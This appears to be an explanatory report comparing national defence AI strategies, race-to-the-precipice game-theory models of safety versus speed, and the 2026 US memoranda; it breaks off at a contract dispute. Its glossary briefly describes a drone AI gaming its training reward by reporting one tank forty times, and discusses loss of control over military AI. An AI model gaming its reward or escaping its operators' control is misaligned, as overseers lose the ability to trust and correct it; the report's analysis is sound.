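# How National Defence AI Strategies Weigh Safety Against Strategic Advantage

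## What is a defence AI strategy, and how can its priorities be read?

A defence AI strategy is a published government document that sets aims and priorities for artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces or national security agencies. Governments began to write them in earnest after 2017. In April of that year, the Pentagon set up Project Maven, a programme to identify targets in surveillance data, and in July China's government published a national AI plan that covered security as well as the economy. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a comparison by a Harvard study group, treats 2017 as the turning point and describes AI before then as far from a strategic military priority.

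The United States, Britain, France, NATO, China, Russia, Japan and India have all since produced something that fits the definition or comes close. These texts vary widely in how binding they are. Some are orders that officials can be disciplined for ignoring, while others are closer to statements of intent.

### Who writes to whom

A defence AI strategy is usually a ministry's statement of policy, mostly about the ministry itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), for example, has more than sixty pages of aims, case studies and photographs, and is meant mainly for "all senior leaders in Defence". Staff are expected to follow it as they would a company plan, but no court will enforce it. The ministry also uses it to signal what it may buy, so that technology firms will invest, and to encourage other states to publish their own approaches, arguing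 that "such public declarations are an important aid to understanding, scrutiny and dialogue".

A document titled a strategy can be a set of orders. One example is "Artificial Intelligence Strategy", a six-page memorandum issued in January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. In it, the secretary writes "I direct" more than a dozen times and sets deadlines of 30, 60, 90 and 180 days.

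A presidential memorandum comes from one level higher. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, goes to fifteen named officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director, who must carry it out. Nobody outside government can force them to, because a closing clause rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity". The work also depends on funding from Congress. A later president can cancel the memorandum in a single sentence, as President Trump did with its Biden-era predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25.

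Binding directives tend to last longer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to the whole department. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the directive has lasted through three changes of president. Its natural readers are the programme managers, lawyers and commanders who need to know whether they may go ahead.

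Technical guidelines are for engineers and testers, and cover how to check a system. Examples include India's 2024 framework for evaluating trustworthy AI and the guideline that Japan's defence ministry issued in 2025 for equipment research. A guideline has as much force as the contract or directive that refers to it, and is only advice if none does.

A white paper explains a government's thinking to parliament, voters and allies. The European Union published one on defence readiness in March 2025. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that AI shares one of the white paper's seven priority areas with quantum, cyber and electronic warfare. The white paper does not require soldiers to do anything differently, and any money or rules would come through other instruments.

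Foreign ministries write diplomatic position papers solely to tell other governments which rules they would like. These papers do not require a country's own army to change anything. China's paper on military AI, which its diplomats presented at the United Nations, carries more weight in any comparison than such papers normally would, because China has no public defence AI strategy.

| Date | State or alliance | Document | Issued by | Legal force |
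|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | France | Report of the AI Task Force | Ministry of Armed Forces | Ministry policy |
| October 2021, revised July 2024 | NATO | AI strategy | Allied governments | Political commitment; each ally carries it out |
| December 2021 | China | Position paper on military applications of AI | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | None; a negotiating position |
| June 2022 | Britain | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | UK Ministry of Defence | Ministry policy, with a few internal orders |
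| 2022 | Russia | Concept for weapons that use AI | Ministry of Defence | Internal guidance, which Russia has described at the UN |
| January 2023 | United States | Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense | Binds the whole department |
| 2024 | India | Framework for evaluating trustworthy AI | Ministry of Defence | Technical guideline |
| November 2024 | Britain | Dependable AI in Defence (JSP 936) | Ministry of Defence | Binds the ministry |
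| June 2025 | Japan | Guideline on responsible AI in equipment research | Ministry of Defense | Technical guideline |
| January 2026 | United States | AI Strategy for the Department of War | Department of War | Orders to the department |
| June 2026 | United States | NSPM-11 | White House | Orders to the executive branch |

Even the documents' dates need some care. Mishra and colleagues date the Chinese paper to 2022, which is a year late. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

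### The vocabulary of safety

Suppose an army buys an image classifier, a program that labels the vehicles in drone pictures as tanks, lorries or ambulances. The contract requires it to find 95 of every 100 tanks in daylight. Before anyone relies on it, the program must go through testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV (TEV&V in British usage). Testing means running the program on pictures and recording its answers. Evaluation means judging whether those answers are good enough for the job. Verification checks the program against its specification, here the 95 in 100. Validation checks it against the real work. A program can pass the other steps and still fail validation, for example if the contractor photographed all its tanks in a desert and the brigade is in a snowy wood. Assurance is a broader term for all the evidence and procedures that justify a commander's confidence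 in the system, before and during use.

The classifier is reliable if it keeps finding its 95 tanks under the conditions in the contract, and robust if it still performs when the weather worsens or the enemy covers the tanks with netting. The White House makes much the same distinction. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", while reliability concerns only "given conditions".

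Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A program that only labels pictures has few ways to be misaligned. But if it also steers a drone, and its developers reward it in training for every tank it reports, it may learn to circle one tank and report it forty times. The program would be misaligned without malfunctioning, because its training rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted.

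Human control or judgment is the role that a document reserves for people in decisions to use force. In the example, an officer looks at the labelled picture and decides whether to fire. States disagree about how much human scrutiny is enough, so a document's exact wording matters. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that "the appropriate level of human oversight, verification and control will vary" with the system, the mission and the setting, which gives the ministry wide discretion.

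Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Forty armed drones that share target lists while enemy jamming disrupts their link to headquarters might create that situation, but a single classifier on a laptop will not, because the officer using it can turn the laptop off. The White House does not define alignment or loss of control. The nearest official term in the American memorandum is controllability, which means that people can watch what a system does and step in to correct it.

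Those drones would be autonomous weapon systems, which this report defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons. Two states can therefore endorse the same statement about autonomous weapons but mean different systems by it.

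### What earlier comparisons found

The largest comparison so far is *The Very Long Game* (2024), a volume of 25 country studies edited by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky. Every contributor answered the same six questions about one country: how it thinks about defence AI, develops it, organises for it, funds it, fields it and trains people for it. They used open sources and interviews with experts, and their studies describe the situation in late 2023 and early 2024. The volume covers all the states in the table above, but not NATO as an organisation.

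Its main finding about strategies is that countries are vague about what they want AI to do, beyond handling more data and deciding faster, and that most of their armed forces want to improve what they already do. Countries differ more clearly in their motives. The United States, China, Russia, India and Japan are among those responding to a particular rival. France belongs to a group that fears falling behind. The largest group sees AI mainly as a way to get more out of existing forces.

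Most of the 25 want AI to complement people rather than replace them, but *The Very Long Game* warns that this preference may not last, since Ukraine and Israel both loosened their rules for battlefield AI once they were at war. Peacetime documents, including every text in the table, are therefore weak evidence of wartime conduct. The book's summary chapter also sometimes counts a single project as a national priority, a weakness its author concedes.

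*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) covers six states: the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. Student fellows at Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They conclude that worry about global competitiveness has become the main motive for putting AI into defence, and that Britain's strategy gives more detail on future intentions than on who will do what.

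Both conclusions are plausible, but the paper is preliminary and relies heavily on press reports. It also contains an error that matters for anyone hoping for agreements between states. Grantland and colleagues write that presidents Biden and Xi agreed to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons. In fact, the two leaders affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much narrower.

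Principles are the easiest part of a strategy to compare and probably the least informative. Mishra and colleagues compared the American, British, Indian and Chinese principles and found that the first three overlap a good deal, while China's are more generic. The Pentagon's 2020 principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and Britain and India have similar lists. The study group concludes that this "thin stratum of agreement obscures more than it reveals", since each state is likely to put the same words into practice differently.

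Spending is mostly a poor guide to priorities because sources count it differently. The United States publishes its budget in detail, yet Clapp puts the Pentagon's unclassified AI investment at about $1.8 billion in 2024, while *The Very Long Game* puts US spending on AI at close to $5 billion a year. For China, Clapp cites estimates that total defence spending is actually 40 to 90 per cent above the announced figure.

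### Five questions for any clause

If principles look alike and budgets resist comparison, the wording of individual clauses is a sensible place to look. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Whom does the clause bind?
2. Does the verb command, or only encourage?
3. Is there a deadline?
4. Who may waive it?
5. What does anybody have to measure?

One sentence in the British strategy begins "We will pioneer and champion innovative approaches to testing, evaluation, verification and validation" and goes on to mention new live and virtual test facilities and a broad range of partners.

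"We" refers to the whole ministry, and near the front of the same document the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", so no particular official has failed if the innovative approaches never appear. The verbs commit the ministry to very little, since it can champion an approach by giving talks about it. The sentence sets no deadline, and it has no waiver clause because it contains no requirement to waive. A waiver clause suggests that a rule is binding, since officials seek permission to skip only what would otherwise stop them. The sentence also doesn't require any measurement, so one new simulator would arguably satisfy it.

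A clause in the strategy's last chapter is more specific. It states that front-line commands, budget holders and several other bodies "will provide a formal response to this Strategy within six months of publication". Because the clause names the bodies, the action and the deadline, senior officials can check whether the responses arrive.

So in these two clauses the ministry was stricter about paperwork than about testing. A fair judgement of British testing as a whole would need many more clauses, because each question applies to only one clause at a time. Right after the sample sentence, for example, the ministry assigns four named bodies to write a framework for testing and certification (again without a date), and a binding directive followed in 2024.

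They also measure firmness, which is different from safety. The Department of War wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, names the office responsible and makes this a main criterion for buying. That clause does well on the questions about who, when and how much, but it is about speed. It is therefore more useful to compare clauses within the same document. If the deadlines and metrics apply to fielding, while the safety passages use only verbs like "champion" and "promote", the strategy fairly clearly puts fielding first, even if the foreword says otherwise.

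### Where the method runs out

Both American documents of 2026 have classified annexes, which could tighten the public rules, loosen them or concern something else. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the absence of a rule from the public text is poor evidence that no such rule exists.

Translation blurs distinctions that matter for reading a strategy's priorities. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* can each mean either "safety" or "security", so the translator's choice can determine whether a passage seems to be about accidents or spies. The choice between "should" and "shall" also often depends on the translator's habits, and the second of the five questions relies on the difference between those words.

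Defence AI strategies also contain self-promotion. The UK Ministry of Defence aims to be the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation "for our size". The White House calls the American military the most effective and moral in history and accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Governments write such passages for voters, allies and rivals, and the passages are weak evidence of what testing offices do in practice.

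Deadlines and numbers are somewhat better evidence because officials can visibly miss them, but they can still be for show. Clapp reports that Russia aimed to automate 30 per cent of its military equipment by 2025. Despite this specific target, outsiders still find it hard to determine how well Russia's military AI works in the field.

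## Why would a state that wants to win accept less safety?

A ministry that sets deadlines for fielding AI but only promises to champion testing may be careless, or it may be responding rationally to a rival. The best-known account of how that could happen is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a short game-theory paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote about teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that the model applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

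### A race between two equal rivals

Suppose two states want the same AI weapon. Each state's capability, which represents its skill and resources, is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Each picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a project down, so a state's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins.

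The winner then uses its weapon. The weapon works with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and its weapon works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a state does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

To find where the two states settle, suppose both have chosen s and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut has two effects:

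- It raises the state's chance of winning by ε/m. (When m is small, the rivals are probably close together, so a small cut is more likely to decide the race.) A win is worth s on average and a loss is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth se. The expected gain is therefore εse/m.
- It makes a disaster more likely, by ε, whenever the state would have won anyway. Equal rivals each win half the time, so the expected cost is ε/2.

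Neither state wants to move once the gain equals the cost, which happens when se/m = 1/2. That gives

s = m/(2e)

with a ceiling of 1, since nobody can be safer than totally safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the solution for n rivals as m/(ne), writing µ for m, and with two rivals this is the same formula.

If m and e are both 1, each state chooses s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If m falls to 0.5 and e stays at 1, s falls to 0.25 and the race ends in disaster three times in four. If m stays at 1 but e falls to 0.5, both states choose total safety and there is no disaster.

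Two sensible governments can end up accepting an even chance of disaster because each gains by cutting safety below its rival's level. With m and e at 1, each state would expect a payoff of 0.5 if both chose total safety. But a state facing a totally safe rival can raise its expected payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its own safety from 1 to about 0.82. The rival's best reply is to drop to about 0.70, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5. Each state then expects a payoff of only 0.25 and is no more likely to win than when both were totally safe.

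For real states, m is roughly how much skill and resources matter compared with shortcuts. It is probably large for jet engines, which take decades of know-how. It may be small for military software that runs on commercial AI models, because rivals can buy or copy similar models and a few weeks saved on testing could decide who fields a system first. Enmity, e, depends on the rival, and Washington would mind a British breakthrough far less than a Chinese one. When the Department of War ranks "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, it is in effect assuming that e is high.

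Armstrong and colleagues think m depends mostly on the technology, so governments can do little to change it except steer research towards approaches where shortcuts give little advantage. They think governments can do more to reduce enmity (e), for instance through joint projects or agreements. Having fewer competitors would also help. When m and e are both 1, adding a third equal competitor lowers everyone's safety from a half to a third.

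### What rivals know about each other

Governments spend heavily on finding out what their rivals can do, but in this model, better information mostly makes a race less safe.

When both capabilities are public, the leader wins and sets its safety to the capability gap divided by e, again capped at 1. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.4. The laggard could overtake only by setting its own safety below 0.2, and its weapon would then work less than a fifth of the time. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the laggard, which is at least as good, so it stays behind. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would find overtaking worthwhile. The race is therefore very dangerous when the gap is narrow and becomes fairly safe as the gap widens.

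The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for the three cases above:

| Case | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, e = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| m = 0.5, e = 1 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| m = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when states know nobody's capability, including their own. When states do know their own capability, also knowing their rival's can lower the risk. In the last row, where enmity is moderate, it falls from 5/9 to 5/12. States that know only their own capability cut safety most when they are weak, whereas states that know both can cut it less when the gap between them is wide.

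The result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) rebuilds the model for two states and adds luck, so the weaker project sometimes wins. In this model, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, and in most other races it reduces the risk.

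They illustrate this with two historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, when the two superpowers were closely matched, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival raced to match it. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the cases are better evidence that governments hurried than that governments skipped safety checks. The Manhattan Project is closer to the model. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he and his colleagues stayed worried until the Trinity test, although their calculations suggested this was improbable. They tested anyway, partly because they did not know how far Germany had got.

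Military AI is probably one of the secretive races, and it is harder to estimate than most. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. Two governments could easily look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

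### When a failed weapon is no advantage

In the race model, a state's score falls as it adds safety. Many soldiers would object. A drone that attacks its own brigade gives no advantage, however early it is deployed, and a target classifier that commanders have learned to ignore is a waste of money. On this view, testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is part of making a weapon effective, so a state that wants to win should want more of it.

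Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure systems. They often accept equipment that is heavier or harder to use than the commercial version because it survives rougher conditions.

How much safety a self-interested state chooses depends on who bears the harm. In the model, a disaster ruins both states equally. If a failure instead crippled only the state that fielded the weapon and left its rival with a payoff of, say, 0.5, then with m and e at 1, safety would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67, because a state would rather let its rival field a bad weapon than win with one. The winner's weapon would still fail a third of the time. If the harm falls on civilians in a third country, it doesn't enter either state's payoff, so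 neither has any reason within the model to prevent it.

Armed forces also skip tests when their own people's lives are at risk. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, killed 30 American service members. Testers had planned 103 tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

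The Osprey case shows that pressure to meet a deadline can override the shared interest in a working weapon, and a race adds another deadline. It is not evidence that races cause accidents, because the Osprey's deadline came from a budget rather than a rival. Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre reports that accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all service member deaths.

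The Osprey at least failed early, when engineers could see the fault and fix it. A classifier that fails only when an enemy hides its tanks under unfamiliar netting may pass every peacetime exercise. If it does, the contractor gets paid and the minister announces that the system is in service years before the fault surfaces in battle. Commercial products get more feedback. Operators of self-driving cars must report crashes on public roads to an American regulator, but a weapon stored in a depot until a war starts produces no comparable record. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws lessons from these cars and recommends more testing partnerships for military AI.

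The least protected people are those on the enemy's side whom a weapon harms only in war. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data. It did not account for phones that were off or children without phones. The attacker loses no aircraft or soldiers because of such an undercount, so wanting effective weapons gives a state little reason to correct it.

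Some failures do end up harming the attacker through the enemy's actions. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that computerised early-warning systems produced many near-miss nuclear crises during the Cold War. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, uses such accidents to make a wider argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS. He argues that superiority, usually defended as a way to deter attacks, does not protect against accidents, because deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". New military technology also spreads quickly, often to states with weaker safety standards and less money to spend on them. A state can therefore win the race to develop a technology and still suffer from other states' accidents with it.

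Danzig expects the American security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways", and doubts that keeping humans in the loop will help much. He bases this forecast on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. Even without a reliable estimate, a state that thinks of safety only as a delay overlooks the harm from such failures, some of which it will suffer itself.

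### Which assumptions fit armed forces?

The assumption of a single finish line fits worst. A state that fields a logistics tool six months after its rival can usually catch up. Even the benefit of being first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is uncertain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the case for racing to build it rests on the expectation that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leader would not necessarily gain one. To gain one over a nuclear power, the leader would also have to undermine its rival's ability to retaliate.

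For most of the systems in defence AI strategies, then, e should be well below 1. When m is 1, any e of 0.5 or less makes total safety the best choice for two equal rivals who know nothing of their capabilities. But leaders may not see it that way. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this will behave as if e were close to 1 for every system.

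Other assumptions are too optimistic. In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter, but in practice the loser fields its weapons too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that all the states then cut safety further, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If both sides' precautions count equally and the higher score still wins, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in their formula when m and e are both 1.

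Real rivals are rarely equal either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, states choose whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A weak laggard, or one that only moderately dislikes its rival, waits unless it catches up. A hostile laggard just behind the leader is willing to deploy before it understands the technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So an American lead over China could be more dangerous than parity if the lead is narrow and the two are hostile enough. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found for public capabilities, largely because a state in the 2022 paper can become safer by waiting without giving up the race.

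The same paper finds that better engineering may not fix the problem. If states are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to deploy it, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Better testing methods can therefore make each weapon less dangerous while the total risk stays the same or rises.

In the original model, defeat is as bad as a disaster when e = 1, the maximum. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its own race model but concedes that it is "likely not realistic". States would probably rather lose to humans than be destroyed by AI. The paper finds that correcting the assumption could make racing more tempting in some cases. A state that minds defeat less has less reason to cut corners during a race, but it also has less to fear from entering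 one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allowing a disaster to harm a state more than victory could benefit it. In its model, two states choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they fear it little enough, they race, especially when neither is far ahead. In between, both may prefer a mutual pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing.

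That reason for restraint applies only to systems that could threaten the state itself. A faulty drone that kills a platoon of its own side's soldiers is a tragedy, but any general staff would accept that loss to avoid losing a war. For ordinary military AI, states have only the weaker incentives described in the previous section: reliability, reputation and the lives of their own soldiers.

Finally, real races go on for years, so a leader can slow down and see what happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that set their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own pace. In one equilibrium, the leader runs a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Armed forces might find it harder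 than firms to pause, because they see less of what their rivals are doing.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre thinks it is wrong, and possibly harmful, to call this an AI arms race, as politicians and journalists often do. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in two rivals' military spending. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget.

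The 0.7 per cent figure doesn't quite settle the matter, because it is a share of the budget and Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows. A tiny share can still double every year. Later estimates don't help much, since analysts count AI spending in different ways. Scharre is more convincing when he says that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and not a weapon. Most of the investment in it is private and has nothing to do with arms.

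He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and they respond in kind. This can happen at any level of spending. If one side automates its decisions to gain speed, the other may feel forced to follow, until the fighting moves too fast for commanders to control. Automated stock trading poses a similar problem, but a regulator can halt trading when prices move too quickly, while nobody has the power to halt a war.

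The dilemma can also lead each side to speed up procurement and field systems before it has finished testing them. The language used to describe the rivalry may itself do damage, because a government acts on what it believes about its rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built up its own missile force in response. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

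Scharre warned in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that countries rushing to win "risk endangering themselves just as much as their opponents". He advises governments to stop announcing an arms race and instead spend visibly on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), because spending is a more convincing signal than a speech. He does not want the United States to stop competing. Dropping the "arms race" label would not end the rivalry, but it might keep officials from assuming that every rival programme is about to succeed.

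### Who pays for lower safety thresholds?

Some advocates of speed argue that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of this position, grants that it has intuitive appeal because better weapons have often deterred attackers. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, make the most direct case against this position, arguing that a state that lowers its safety thresholds to beat a rival may end up weaker than that rival as a result.

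A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Engineers often express it as a permitted failure rate. One common scale for safety-critical systems has four bands. In the lowest, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and in the highest, no more than 0.01 per cent. If a classifier meant to stop strikes on ambulances recognises 95 of every 100 ambulances, it fails 5 per cent of the time and falls in the lowest band. Whether that is good enough depends on what society will tolerate, and Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives and regulators to decide, not the companies that sell the model.

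They object in particular to general benchmarks, which test a model on a broad set of tasks and are weak evidence of whether it can do a given military job. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. An army that accepts a high benchmark score in place of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) has lowered its safety threshold without deciding to do so.

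A state that accepts less safety also puts itself at risk. Its own personnel work with systems that may fail in conditions the developers didn't foresee. If its weapons depend on commercial models, an enemy who tampers with a model or its training data may also compromise the weapons. And because civilian and military engineers borrow each other's standards, lax rules for weapons could eventually spread to power stations and policing at home.

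The security argument is the most persuasive of these, because a rival can exploit the haste directly. But the paper documents weaknesses in AI systems without comparing a state that lowered its thresholds with one that kept them, so it can't show that the losses outweigh the benefits of fielding earlier. It also goes too far in claiming that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The case for thresholds requires only the weaker claim that nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar conditions will make a system fail.

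Khlaaf and Myers West also point out that American engineers developed strict risk thresholds for nuclear technology at the height of the Cold War, so rivalry did not make such rules impossible. Chauncey Starr, one of the pioneers, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But his limit was for power stations, whose accidents would have killed Americans in peacetime, in view of voters and regulators. A similar limit would be much harder to establish for AI weapons that might fail abroad in the middle of a war.

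## How do the United States' 2026 documents weigh speed against assurance?

The United States issued two major texts on military AI in the first half of 2026, and officials have to follow both. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department that "speed wins". In June President Trump ordered the department to adopt only AI designed to be reliable and controllable, and to do so quickly.

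### The position before 2025

Speed was already a goal before 2025. The Department of Defense adopted its five ethical principles in 2020, and the last, "governable", meant roughly that people should be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. But its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) had the subtitle "Accelerating Decision Advantage". According to the Department of the Air Force, the strategy combined earlier guidance so that the department could "scale advanced capabilities".

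The firmest limits came from the Biden White House in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) and its accompanying framework. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum risk practices for agencies, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a Washington privacy group. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or take humans out of steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials can tell much more easily whether they have broken rules like these than whether they have broken a principle such as "responsible".

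### What the January memorandum orders

In the Department of War's memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth describes military AI as a race from the first paragraph and builds the strategy around seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff. Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and each had six months to give its users a first demonstration.

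Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. Besides its technical sense in AI, the word can mean agreement among the Pentagon offices concerned, and the sentence follows a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may only be objecting to the time it takes to get that agreement. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, which covers a later Navy document that repeats the sentence, takes it to be about AI systems. That is the more natural reading in a strategy on AI. If it is correct, the secretary has told commanders to accept some systems that may not pursue the goals their users set.

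The ranking has no exceptions, so the same sentence covers both a chatbot that drafts leave requests and an agent that helps to choose targets. The ranking is reasonable for the chatbot, since a bad draft wastes a few minutes, but it is much harder to defend for the agent.

The order to have new models ready within 30 days of their public release is the clause most likely to conflict with testing. Suppose a brigade's planning tool runs on a commercial model, and its testers need six weeks to check each new version against the brigade's real work. The brigade must then either field the new version nearly two weeks before the tests end or miss the target. Testing only what has changed would save time, but testers would have trouble deciding what to leave out because a new version of a large model can behave differently on almost any task. Hegseth orders the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO)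 to make 30-day deployment possible and does not order every unit to update that fast. But he also makes 30-day deployment "a primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants more time for tests may lose the contract.

Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to data sharing", authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The sentence is clumsy, but the word "other" puts testing among the policies that inhibit fielding, and most officials will probably read it that way. It could also be read as an order to remove whatever holds up testing, just as it is an order to remove whatever holds up data sharing. Hegseth adds that officials should approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

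A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. That covers the department's own rules, apparently including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The public text sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the board to report them.

The under secretary for research and engineering sets up this board. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records that the department moved the CDAO under the same official in August 2025. So one person supervises both the office that must field AI quickly and the board that can waive the rules slowing that work. The public text doesn't assign anyone to argue for keeping a rule.

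### What the department must measure

The metrics probably matter more than the slogans, because funding depends on them. Hegseth orders the CDAO to measure deployment speed and operational cycle time for the seven projects and report both monthly. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The department will rely "principally" on those results to decide which tools get more money and which to retire. The office also had 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity", which is also a main criterion for buying. Hegseth uses the term to mean truthful answers free of ideological "tuning".

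None of these metrics measures reliability. The words "reliability" and "safety" don't appear in the public text, although the classified annex may contain measures of both. Mission impact might reveal some failures, since a tool that keeps misleading its users should score badly. Usage is a weaker check because Hegseth tells budget reviewers to look at exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, which gives commanders a reason to use a tool whether or not their troops trust it.

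For quality control, the department plans to rely on soldiers to find faults. It will give them AI, collect feedback "within days not years" and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Software companies work this way, and for office tools it is often better than a long laboratory trial. It works badly for faults that appear only in war, and it does not help civilians on the other side, who have no way to report faults to the department.

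### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum's most contentious order gives the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejects models with usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

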